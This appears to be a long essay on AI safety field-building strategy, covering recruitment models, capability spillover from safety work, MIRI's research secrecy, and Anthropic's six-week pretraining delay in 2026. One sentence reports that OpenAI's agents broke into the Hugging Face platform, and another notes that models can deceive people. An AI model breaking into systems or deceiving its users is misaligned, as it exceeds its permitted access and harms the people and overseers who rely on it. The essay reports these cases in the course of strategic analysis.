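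That is a reason to care about reputation rather than the character of recruits. In a foreword he added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt came closer to Bostrom's concern. He had left out the difficulty of communicating and coordinating within a large movement. Because of that difficulty, and because extra work in the same area achieves less and less, doubling a movement's size might produce much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute. The best policy might then be to recruit as many as possible of the people who are very well placed to help, and few others, which for some problems could mean quite a small community.

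His advice was different for existential risk, where he thought a shortage of credible direct work was itself holding back growth. He recommended doing research that showed there were credible ways to help, even if other research would have had a bigger effect in the short term. In global poverty, he thought the movement already had proven interventions to show people, so a bit more recruiting was probably worth more than a bit more direct work. So the best-known model of movement growth in this community came from someone who thought people worried about AI should keep researching, and that some of their research should also serve as recruitment. He gave this advice in 2015, and the field now has far more work to point to.

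### Dividing people and money over time

Movements also have money, which they can spend on direct work, spend on recruiting, or invest. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021) models both people and money. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money to donate. The problem is to find how to divide people and money at each point in time so that the movement does the most good in total.

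The part that matters most here is the equation for membership. With simpler letters than Sempere used in the March 2021 draft of the full paper, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, it is

yearly change in members = −d × L + b × (M^λ × R^(1−λ))^ε

L is the number of members, and d is the share who leave or die each year. M is the money spent on recruiting, R is the number of members who recruit, and b is the ease of recruiting, which can change over time. λ is the weight of money relative to people. ε sets how quickly returns diminish. With ε at 0.44, the value in Sempere's 2020 draft, doubling both the money and the recruiters brings in only 36% more people. A second equation tracks the movement's capital, which grows through investment returns and members' donations and shrinks as the movement spends.

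Sempere needed those diminishing returns to get sensible answers. Without them, if persuading someone takes less than a typical member is willing to give, the best plan is for recruiters to recruit more recruiters in an almost instantaneous loop that, in his words, quickly "takes over the world". A related problem is that recruiting for one more year before starting any direct work can always look better than starting now, even though recruiting forever achieves nothing. Section 2's puzzle about friends who always persuade other friends is an informal version of this problem.

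#### Three versions, three results

Sempere's conclusions changed substantially as he revised the model. In the 2020 draft, almost everybody should earn money in the near term. The share of members doing direct work eventually falls towards zero, a result he compared to a Ponzi scheme, though in his simulations this happens only in the very long run. In the March 2021 draft, the workforce ends up almost entirely in direct work or almost entirely in recruiting, depending on whether membership, left to itself, grows faster than a figure based on investment returns. Trammell strongly suspected, according to a note in the draft, that membership left to itself shrinks, in which case the movement should basically concentrate on direct work. In the version published in November 2021, total membership levels off and the shares of members in recruiting and direct work become constant, but nearly all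 the money goes to one or the other.

The change from endless growth to a fixed size came from an assumption about money. In the comments on *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere explained that a movement can grow forever if it can always buy another recruit. If recruiting also takes members' time, and each extra hour brings in fewer people, departures eventually equal arrivals. In his simplified case, a movement of size L with everyone recruiting gains log(L) members a year and loses a fixed share of L. Growth stops at a size of about 36 (in whatever units the model counts people) if 10% of members leave each year, and at about 171 if 3% leave. The difference in departure rates that took eleven years to become worthwhile in the small model therefore makes this movement nearly five times as large.

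How much a movement should spend on recruiting also depends on how quickly it loses members. With the formula and parameter values in the 2020 draft, a movement that loses 3% of its members a year should spend about four times as much on recruiting as one that loses 10%, if recruiting is equally easy for both. This is a good reason to choose people who will stay. But Sempere's model supports commitment only in the sense of not leaving. Its members are otherwise identical, so it can't represent a person who is more honest than another, or one who would scrap a dangerous prototype.

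#### Patience

The published results hold only for what Sempere calls a patient movement, one for which

δ < r − γ × η

Here δ is the yearly discount on the future, which includes the yearly risk of catastrophe or of losing the money; r is the return on investments (not the number of recruits, as above); γ is the growth of labour productivity; and η measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. The 2020 draft used a return of 6%, wage growth of 3% and an η of 1.1, so the right-hand side was 2.7%. Its δ was 0.5%, so the movement counted as patient. Sempere looked at timescales of 1,000 to 10,000 years and suggested that such a movement should aim to be in the same category as Christianity and Confucianism.

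AI safety fails the test by a wide margin if each year brings a 5% chance that advanced AI arrives and further safety work comes too late, because that chance belongs in δ. The long-run results then don't apply to it. Sempere wrote in the 2020 draft that including existential risks might favour less patient plans, and in the published post that the model doesn't cover a movement that can reduce δ by preventing a catastrophe soon, which is what AI safety researchers are trying to do. The model also leaves out research that makes later work more productive.

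In the March 2021 draft, the best amount to spend on recruiting doesn't depend on how rich the movement is, and this result seems likely to hold even if the horizon is short. Sempere thought the likely reason is that a movement should keep recruiting until the return falls from, say, 10% a year to the 6% its money could earn elsewhere. A movement that is too poor to spend that much and can't borrow should at first put nearly all its money into growth. This agrees with Bostrom's advice to early funders, but implies that the advice no longer applies once the easy recruits have joined.

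The published model also has implications for a field that becomes rich. Sempere and Trammell concluded that earning money to donate had plausibly become less valuable relative to direct work, because effective altruism's capital had grown faster than its labour. The same may soon happen in AI safety. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects far more funding very soon, from Anthropic donors and from wider alarm about AI. Good people and projects would then be scarcer than money, and they take time to produce.

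Some readers thought that Sempere's diagram lacked an arrow from achievements to recruiting. One said that AI safety would attract more people if it seemed to be making real headway. Sempere agreed that this could raise the value of direct work, but doubted that it would overturn his conclusions, partly because doing twice as much good doesn't impress people much more. If he is right, the first few visible successes will attract most of the people whom research can attract.

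### When AI overtakes the recruits

In all these models, a recruit's work keeps its value until the horizon ends. A commenter on Bergal's post challenged that assumption in March 2026, guessing that perhaps half of the coming year's newcomers would never catch up with frontier AI at research. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

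The small model can represent this worry in two ways. If half of the open recruits contribute nothing, recruiting takes eight years to break even instead of four. If AI makes all human research worthless after two or three years, the gain from a year of open recruiting is between 0.4 and 0.76, and the researcher should have stayed in the laboratory. So if only research output counts, the objection is strong, and it gets stronger as AI improves.

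But the same automation lowers the value of research done now. If AI systems in 2028 can reproduce a 2026 result in an afternoon, the researcher who found it has contributed only two years' use of it, which is Bostrom's point about discoveries. Suppose this halves the value of a year of research today. Recruiting then needs to yield only 0.5 researcher-years to be the better choice, and open recruiting yields that much over a three-year horizon. The objection to recruiting is strongest when research results are needed soon, for example because companies need them to make the next generation of systems safe.

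#### Replies about speed

Bergal replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, except for much younger people such as high-school students, though another commenter said that some of these were just as quick. In the small model with a three-year horizon, recruits who start after six months instead of a year raise the gain from 0.76 to at most 0.96, which is still below 1. Bergal's argument therefore also requires a higher r, and Bergal does believe that persuading people is easy.

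Someone else argued that field-building attracts the smartest people, who will use AI models to fill the gaps in their knowledge. The original commenter accepted that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, but expected that people without a minimum background in AI safety would soon find that an AI agent could do their job, even if that job was managing other AI agents. Better tools help newcomers learn faster but also raise the standard they have to reach, and it's hard to say which effect will be larger.

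#### Work other than research

The more important reply came from a commenter who argued that research accounts for very little of the field's impact. The other work this commenter had in mind was explaining the stakes to people and building tools that could help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The commenter thinks that most current alignment research is useless, and that the same is true of most work in any field.

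The original commenter replied that research ability matters even for people whose eventual impact is outside research. Mentors gain little from working with a newcomer who can't contribute, so the newcomer gets fewer chances to advance. This seems true of programmes that pair newcomers with researchers, but the commenter conceded that it applies much less to policy and communications.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the case for policy in more detail. It describes four stages for policymakers: knowing that serious people see a big problem, becoming convinced of the danger, actively pushing for safety, and doing so even when it requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated. In the author's experience, senior policymakers typically haven't reached the first stage when a first meeting begins. If so, the field badly needs people who can explain the problem, and an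 AI system's skill at research doesn't replace them. But the evidence is one advocate's impression of their own meetings, and it supports recruiting persuasive people with access to officials much more than it supports another course for programmers.

AI that can replace researchers may also leave very little time to train people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, the world could go through a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing and AI doesn't improve its own software. At that speed, someone who starts a three-year training programme would finish it after thirty years' worth of progress. People who will make decisions in that period therefore need to be ready before it starts. This favours recruiting early, although the recruits would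 judge and oversee research that AI carries out.

A single horizon is therefore too crude. Human research may lose most of its value in three years while people still have to check results, advise governments and decide whether to deploy a system for several years after that. Suppose that open recruits do ordinary research until the third year, and that their oversight from then until the tenth is worth half as much as their research was. A year of recruiting then gains about 1.6 researcher-years, well above the one year spent on it. If a selective programme finds people with good enough judgement that their work keeps its full value throughout, it gains 2.4 researcher-years and comes out well ahead, whereas it narrowly lost before on the same ten-year horizon. That result requires the programme to recognise good judgement in people who have not yet had to use it.

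## What holding back technical work costs and gains

Recruiting people to work on AI safety can add to the danger it is meant to reduce, because some recruits will go on to speed up AI. Safety research can also speed up AI when companies use it to build better products. The resulting speed-up in AI capabilities is called spillover. A group that holds back capability-relevant work gives up results, reputation and perhaps recruits. In return, everyone gets more time to prepare if spillover is large, but very little if it is small.

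### Estimates of spillover

The most explicit estimate comes from an online debate soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. One participant, who had done early work on training models from human feedback, guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, overall progress would be less than 1% faster. The participant reasoned that another 10% of researchers working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, since they would crowd each other and progress also depends on computing power. On this reasoning, safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed anything up.

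If advanced AI is otherwise ten years away, a 1% increase in speed brings it about five weeks closer, and a 3% increase about fifteen weeks. Neither percentage comes from data. The participant called the argument rough, recommended looking at the facts of each case, and had a personal stake in the answer.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as spillover. One researcher wanted to count only gains in general abilities such as accuracy, planning and efficiency. Interpretability research looks harmless by that standard, and this researcher couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. The participant with the 1% estimate replied that if commercial value counts too, hardly any useful safety work is free of spillover. Companies can't use a system for many purposes if it breaks easily or confidently states falsehoods, so research on robustness or honesty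 makes AI more valuable.

For this participant, it followed that avoiding spillover altogether is the wrong aim. Ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress are better than one unit of safety progress alone, if every unit takes about the same labour. The quantity to maximise is roughly

safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the harm that a given amount of acceleration does. In the example, refusing the mixed project is right only if X is above nine. A group that refuses all capability-relevant work is behaving as if X were enormous, and the participant had seen no reasonable calculation from the safety community to support that.

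But an average can hide a few very large effects. The same participant thought that people concerned about safety had sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which they did deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities. Such decisions are easier to identify and prevent than the side effects of many safety papers.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known candidate for large spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano developed the method while leading alignment research at OpenAI, which later used it to make ChatGPT.

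In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people judging what a model does, so researchers needed to learn how to train models on such judgements. But he didn't claim that all later work on RLHF was good. He wrote that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and that progress in RLHF is not automatically progress in alignment.

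Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck and drawn in investment. He recalled that Christiano had once thought such a large effect unlikely, because if a lack of human feedback had been holding back products, people who wanted to build products would already have been working on it. Habryka thought ChatGPT's success made that argument look weak. He also thought it plausible that nobody else would have done the work, but Christiano was sceptical.

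In another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defender of the research accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%. The commenter guessed that this would bring human-level AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Another estimate in the thread attributed $50 billion to $125 billion, a quarter of the same total, to ChatGPT and similar products. If the effect grows in proportion, that would bring human-level AI ten to twelve weeks closer.

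Even the larger figure for investment gives a speed-up of about three months. That estimate could be far too low if ChatGPT also started a race between companies, since a race affects how carefully they work as well as how much they spend. It overstates RLHF's effect if someone else would soon have developed the method, or if ChatGPT drew so many users mainly because it was free and open to everyone.

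The participant in the earlier debate blamed the launch. Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational system long before and used it for research without attracting attention, even though it believed public demonstrations would help it raise money. On this view, a company can avoid much of the spillover by holding back a product while its researchers keep working on safety and publishing. The company loses revenue, but the field still gains nearly all the same knowledge.

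### How many capability researchers one safety researcher makes up for

Spillover also comes from people who enter AI through a safety programme and then take a job in capability research. The offset ratio is how many extra capability researchers one extra safety researcher makes up for. In 2023 the mentoring programme MATS put it at 5 to 10 for its median participant, reasoning that most capability researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research has more easy problems left. In a 2026 forum comment, the programme put the ratio nearer 100, but added that 10 wasn't a crazy figure. Both estimates are judgements with no calculation behind them.

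According to the same comment, MATS alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capability job. If the offset ratio is k, the net gain from nine such people, measured in safety researchers, is

8 − 1/k

This is positive whenever k is above 1/8. It comes to 7.8 if k is 5 and 7.99 if k is 100, so the difference between the two estimates hardly matters. A programme with this record does net harm only if one capability researcher does more damage than eight safety researchers can make up for.

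That reassuring result holds for typical researchers. Suppose that 800 alumni work on safety and 100 on capabilities, and that k is 5. The 100 cancel the work of 20 safety researchers. But if one of them speeds up AI as much as 4,000 typical capability researchers would, perhaps by founding a frontier company, the 100 together cancel the work of about 820 safety researchers, and the programme does net harm. If k is 100, that one person would have to match about 80,000 typical capability researchers to cancel the programme's benefit, so the choice of k matters a great deal here.

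MATS's own reasoning implies that such outliers are more likely. If most capability researchers achieve very little, a small minority must account for most of the progress, and a figure for the median person leaves that minority out. An exceptional safety researcher could shift the result the other way. The calculation also counts everyone with a safety job as harmless, so anyone who developed RLHF on an alignment team would be among the eight.

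Most MATS participants were already studying machine learning or a related subject, and MATS believes they would have ended up in AI regardless. If so, the programme didn't cause the harm that some of them go on to do. MATS also tries to deter people who want a route into industry by offering grants much smaller than the pay for an industry internship and by asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety.

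### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, held back more of its work than most safety groups. In 2018 it decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay critical of such policies, quotes an insider's account of why MIRI limited what its staff shared. MIRI's leaders believed they had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They worried that if staff discussed their work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through the community to OpenAI and speed up its progress. The insider concluded that MIRI had been "overly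 cautious", had too little evidence for this theory and should have shared more.

The policy's gains are hard to judge because outsiders don't know which results MIRI withheld, so they can't tell whether those results would have helped anyone build more capable AI. The costs are a little easier to see. One reader of the essay observed that MIRI, despite its early start, no longer led the discussion of AI safety, and attributed this partly to its lack of significant publications since the mid-2010s. But that gap began before the 2018 policy, so the policy can't fully explain it. Another reader thought secrecy had been a reasonable bet while MIRI was optimistic about its research, and noted that MIRI had recently been publishing much more.

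MIRI now tries to influence governments in public. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. The agreement would limit the scale of training, ban some research, and include ways to verify compliance. This strategy needs a wide audience, which MIRI deliberately gave up under its 2018 policy.

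There appear to be no published figures on how secrecy affected MIRI's hiring. Secrecy could have helped by putting off people who wanted to build a reputation, leaving those who cared only about the problem. But it left applicants without recent work to judge, and anyone who joined might leave years later with nothing to show another employer. It also keeps out critics who might find mistakes, which gives truth-seeking people another reason to hesitate.

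Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has described a partial solution to this problem. A journal could check a result, record who found it first, and announce only that it exists until publication is safe. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Such a system would give researchers credit for work they withhold, but outsiders still couldn't learn from it or correct it.

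### The case against withdrawing

MIRI's policy is an example of what *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* calls individual withdrawal. Other examples are a student avoiding an AI doctorate because it would mean publishing useful papers, and an engineer leaving a frontier company so as not to contribute to its progress.

The essay's main argument is that if everyone who worries about AI risk leaves capability research, others will carry on, and the people who build advanced AI will be less careful. Companies with fewer worried employees will also hire fewer safety researchers. Safety researchers who work elsewhere will have less computing power and poorer access to the newest models, and the companies will be less interested in what they find.

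Withdrawal also weakens the public case for safety. When the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, its top signatories were famous AI researchers, and the essay argues that the statement was influential because these people had advanced the technology themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It would carry much less weight if the signatories had all left years before. But signing a petition takes little effort, and most of them presumably kept working on the next model.

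The essay doesn't estimate how much time withdrawal gains, and leaves readers to judge whether that time is worth what researchers give up. If the guess of less than 1% is about right, one researcher's withdrawal gains almost no time. The argument is weaker for the few people who might discover something important or who make decisions such as whether to train a much larger model.

A long reply to the essay defended choosing case by case. It argued that someone who takes a job at OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what they are actually working on, whether they have any influence, and whether colleagues are changing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. The reply also described a type of result that is better kept private: a researcher's idea about how advanced AI will work. If the idea is right, the people building AI will discover it anyway, and safety researchers can discuss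 it openly then. Until then, the researcher can keep thinking about it without publishing. The drawback is that other safety researchers start work on it later, which matters more if advanced AI arrives soon after the discovery.

### The case for restraint

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought the AI safety community had dismissed slowing down with little consideration. She found it strange that people willing to attempt something as hard as aligning a superintelligence thought it hopeless to persuade others not to build one. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

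Much of her essay answers the claim that nobody can resist valuable technologies. Societies have slowed or avoided many of them out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

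These examples show that restraint is possible, though the vaccine ban also shows that it can do harm. In most of them, a law, a professional norm or public disgust restrained nearly everybody, so they are much better evidence for slowing a whole industry than for a single laboratory holding back while its rivals continue.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez were more specific in 2022, recommending that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers work on "buying time", compared with the 20% they thought were doing so, and that 20% to 40% of community-builders do the same. They mostly had in mind active work, such as tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, experiments that make abstract worries concrete, and meetings between researchers at rival companies. If companies took the danger more seriously and knew what to do about it, they would publish and scale up less.

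Their argument resembles the case for recruiting. A researcher who delays advanced AI by a year gives every other alignment researcher an extra year. They thought the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher could do far more by giving the best ones time than by competing with them. With a thousand full-time people in the field, each day of delay adds almost three researcher-years. In the last section's model, a year of open recruiting adds 1.4 researcher-years over a five-year horizon. Someone who could delay AI by a single day would do better than someone who recruits for a year, but very few people can be confident of achieving even that delay.

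They thought the most serious objection was that if only the careful companies hold back, a less careful one may overtake them. Their best guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic led less safety-conscious competitors by more than six months. They accepted some risk of losing that lead because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to the plan in the comments on *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) because he doubted the quality of people's arguments for working on alignment. He said he had asked at least 19 people to make that case to him, and only two gave an argument he didn't think was clearly flawed. Many of the others had no good answer when he asked why a larger version of a model that mostly does what its users want wouldn't keep doing so. Shah thought large-scale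 outreach by people like these would probably do harm, since it might slow AI only by spreading false beliefs. He recommended joining a company's safety or governance team instead, where people already do much of what the proposal asked for.

The sample was small, and Shah judged the answers himself. One commenter replied that a person can do good technical work without being able to make the whole case, and might learn to make it within a few months. Another thought Shah undervalued a general sense that the risk is real. Still, the experiment is relevant to recruiting for commitment because it suggests that many people in the field shared its central worry but couldn't defend it against an obvious objection, as one would expect if the field had been better at selecting for agreement than for truth-seeking.

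### Early and late delays

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez would rather have an extra year just before advanced AI arrives than earlier, because the field will then be larger, know more about the systems in question and have AI assistants. They thought a year of alignment research with such assistants could plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative, and thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His company gained from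 the speed of those years, so he has an interest in believing that slowing down earlier would have been pointless. But his reasoning doesn't depend on who he is, and it matches Bostrom's assumption that safety research will advance fastest once people have the real system to study.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, which considers only the interests of people now alive, goes further and often favours speeding up the early phase. As Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) explains, the simplest version compares the risk of a launch with the certainty of dying anyway. Suppose that someone has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases this person's expected lifespan whenever

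(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

Bostrom's model gives more cautious results when it treats the launch date as a choice. Waiting is most worthwhile if safety research advances at a moderate pace. If it advances very fast, the risk soon falls anyway, and if it hardly advances at all, waiting achieves little. Bostrom warns against basing policy directly on the model, because a real pause could drive development underground, bring in the military, or let computing power build up so that later progress is more explosive.

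The model is a poor guide for a single company, because a pause between building a system and deploying it is useful only if the company is able to take it. A developer that speeds up the early phase alongside several rivals may want to stop for several months when those rivals are only a few weeks behind. Whether speeding up is wise then depends on whether the rivals would stop too.

### Anthropic's delay

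On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data.) Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Because Anthropic delayed the model for safety and not to recruit anyone, this is not an example of Bostrom's trade.

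The six-week delay suggests that one company can gain only a little time by itself. The AI Futures Project calculates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The gain is much shorter than the delay because research and development continue during the six weeks. If the field has a thousand people, two to three days equal about five to eight researcher-years.

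Anthropic loses far more time by holding back than the world gains. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that holds back alone can lose much of its lead while giving the world only a few extra days.

But the safety work done during the delay probably matters more than the days of delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. In six weeks, 100 people do about eleven and a half person-years of work, which is more than the delay itself gives everyone else, and the total grows if they stay. Better security could also matter more than a few days of delay. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who has since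 joined OpenAI's board, said that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the most advanced system, and the companies could not slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. If he is right, six weeks spent on security could make a longer pause possible later.

Outsiders can't yet confirm that Anthropic gave anything up. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another expected an employee to expose such a deception. That would require staff willing to risk their jobs over safety, the kind of people Bostrom wanted the field to recruit.

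#### Longer waits and joint action

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Lifland's median estimates are that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their similar results don't confirm each other. In both, a rule applied to every new model causes a much longer delay than one late start.

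The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

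Some people inside the companies also want joint action. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff, said companies must coordinate "to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls, without which the extra time does little good.

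### Whether restraint attracts people

There is little evidence that holding back technical work brings in better people. The most direct is testimony from Amodei, who writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in it. If he is right, a precaution that slows technical work can attract committed people and also spread to competitors.

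Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but doubts that the reasons candidates give are always sincere. They know that Anthropic wants employees who fit its culture, so they have a motive to praise its precautions. Amodei gives no figures for the effect. Anthropic also offers recruits work on some of the world's most capable models, so a small laboratory that took the same precautions without such models might attract hardly anyone.

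Anthropic's precautions have one advantage over MIRI's secrecy as a way to recruit, which is that applicants can check them. Applicants can read about a delayed model or a waiting period, compare it with what other companies do, and ask employees whether the company kept its word, but they can't do this with a result they have never heard of. A group that hopes to gain people by holding back therefore has to be open about the sacrifice, and should keep publishing enough other work for good researchers to want to join.

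## Groups that built a community before doing research

Long before MIRI turned to secrecy, it made a trade closer to the one Bostrom proposed. From about 2006 to early 2013 it put most of its effort into writing, conferences and a community devoted to clear thinking, and published little technical research. The community outgrew the institute, and in 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, opened a large shared office in Berkeley for community members. Lightcone closed the office a year and a half later because the people in charge had come to doubt that a bigger community was good for the world.

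### MIRI's community-building years

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong once he looked into the problem. Around 2003, the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself.

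Until 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky was the only person at the Singularity Institute, and he did research. By 2006 most of the institute's work was outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, which drew many of LessWrong's early readers.

Yudkowsky explained this order in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He argued that some causes benefit when people in general think more clearly, because seeing the case for them takes unusually clear thinking. He considered his institute an extreme example. After "years of bogging down", he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He expected many of them to take up other projects and didn't mind, since supporters of other causes could also spread clear thinking, and his own cause would get some of the benefit.

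Yudkowsky tried to teach truth-seeking, one of the two qualities Bostrom wanted, and hoped that enough of his readers would turn out to have the other, a commitment to safety. One supporter admitted in a comment that they had worried Yudkowsky was writing blog posts instead of working out the theory of Friendly AI, but found the essay reassuring. A harsher reader replied that nobody can make another person rational, and that Yudkowsky was creating rationalists "after his own image".

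### What MIRI gave up and whom it gained

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, listed the institute's published work on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012. The list included only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers. Yudkowsky had a new decision theory by about 2005 but didn't write it up in much detail until 2009. It seemed to Muehlhauser that MIRI published about as much progress in 2013, the first year it tried to, as in all previous years combined.

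At its 2013 rate, MIRI would have produced about seven times as much from 2006 to 2012 as it had actually published by then. The research it gave up was less than this, because it couldn't have worked at that rate in 2006. Almost everyone at its 2013 workshops was under 30, so most of them were under 23 in 2006. Muehlhauser also thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops made that year. Outreach therefore seems to have delayed writing up the research more than the research itself.

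The community brought in researchers MIRI didn't have to employ. After a workshop in 2010, much of the progress on Yudkowsky's approach came from a mailing list on decision theory, mostly from outsiders such as Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Stuart Armstrong.

It also brought in a major donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, that he knew only a little of the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which he had first heard about from the institute. About a decade later, he lent Lightcone roughly $16 million to buy a hotel for the community. This is the kind of compounding Bostrom hoped for, although someone else might well have told Tallinn about the problem if the institute had not.

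### The turn to research

MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting back on outreach. It wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. MIRI had already moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit.

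Mathematics seemed a good choice partly because it could attract researchers. Research on AI strategy rests on assumptions that few academics share, but a mathematician can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries. Within hours of MIRI posting one draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read it and commented. Muehlhauser also found that technical work attracted the brightest people more easily than strategy did. He wanted those people to think about strategy too, so he invited some workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*.

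In 2013 MIRI held five workshops with 35 researchers. It received 227 serious applications from June to December and judged 60 of the applicants promising. Twenty-three of those attended a workshop that year, and about half of them were newcomers who had had little or no contact with MIRI. Only three of the 35 researchers had faculty posts, and Muehlhauser wanted more experienced participants. Nate Soares, who later led the institute, was one of the newcomers. He prepared by working through textbooks that MIRI recommended on its website.

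Muehlhauser concluded that people who thought about the problems from the perspective of Friendly AI had made by far the most progress, while people who saw them as interesting puzzles could work all day on something closely related and contribute nothing. This supports recruiting for commitment, but MIRI was judging progress by its own idea of what mattered, and people who shared its perspective were more likely to meet that standard. Seeing why a puzzle matters for safety is also much easier than giving up a career for it.

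### The October 2013 meeting

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of their strategy: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is an edited transcript of the meeting. Both sides agreed that the field needed more people than MIRI had, but disagreed about which people.

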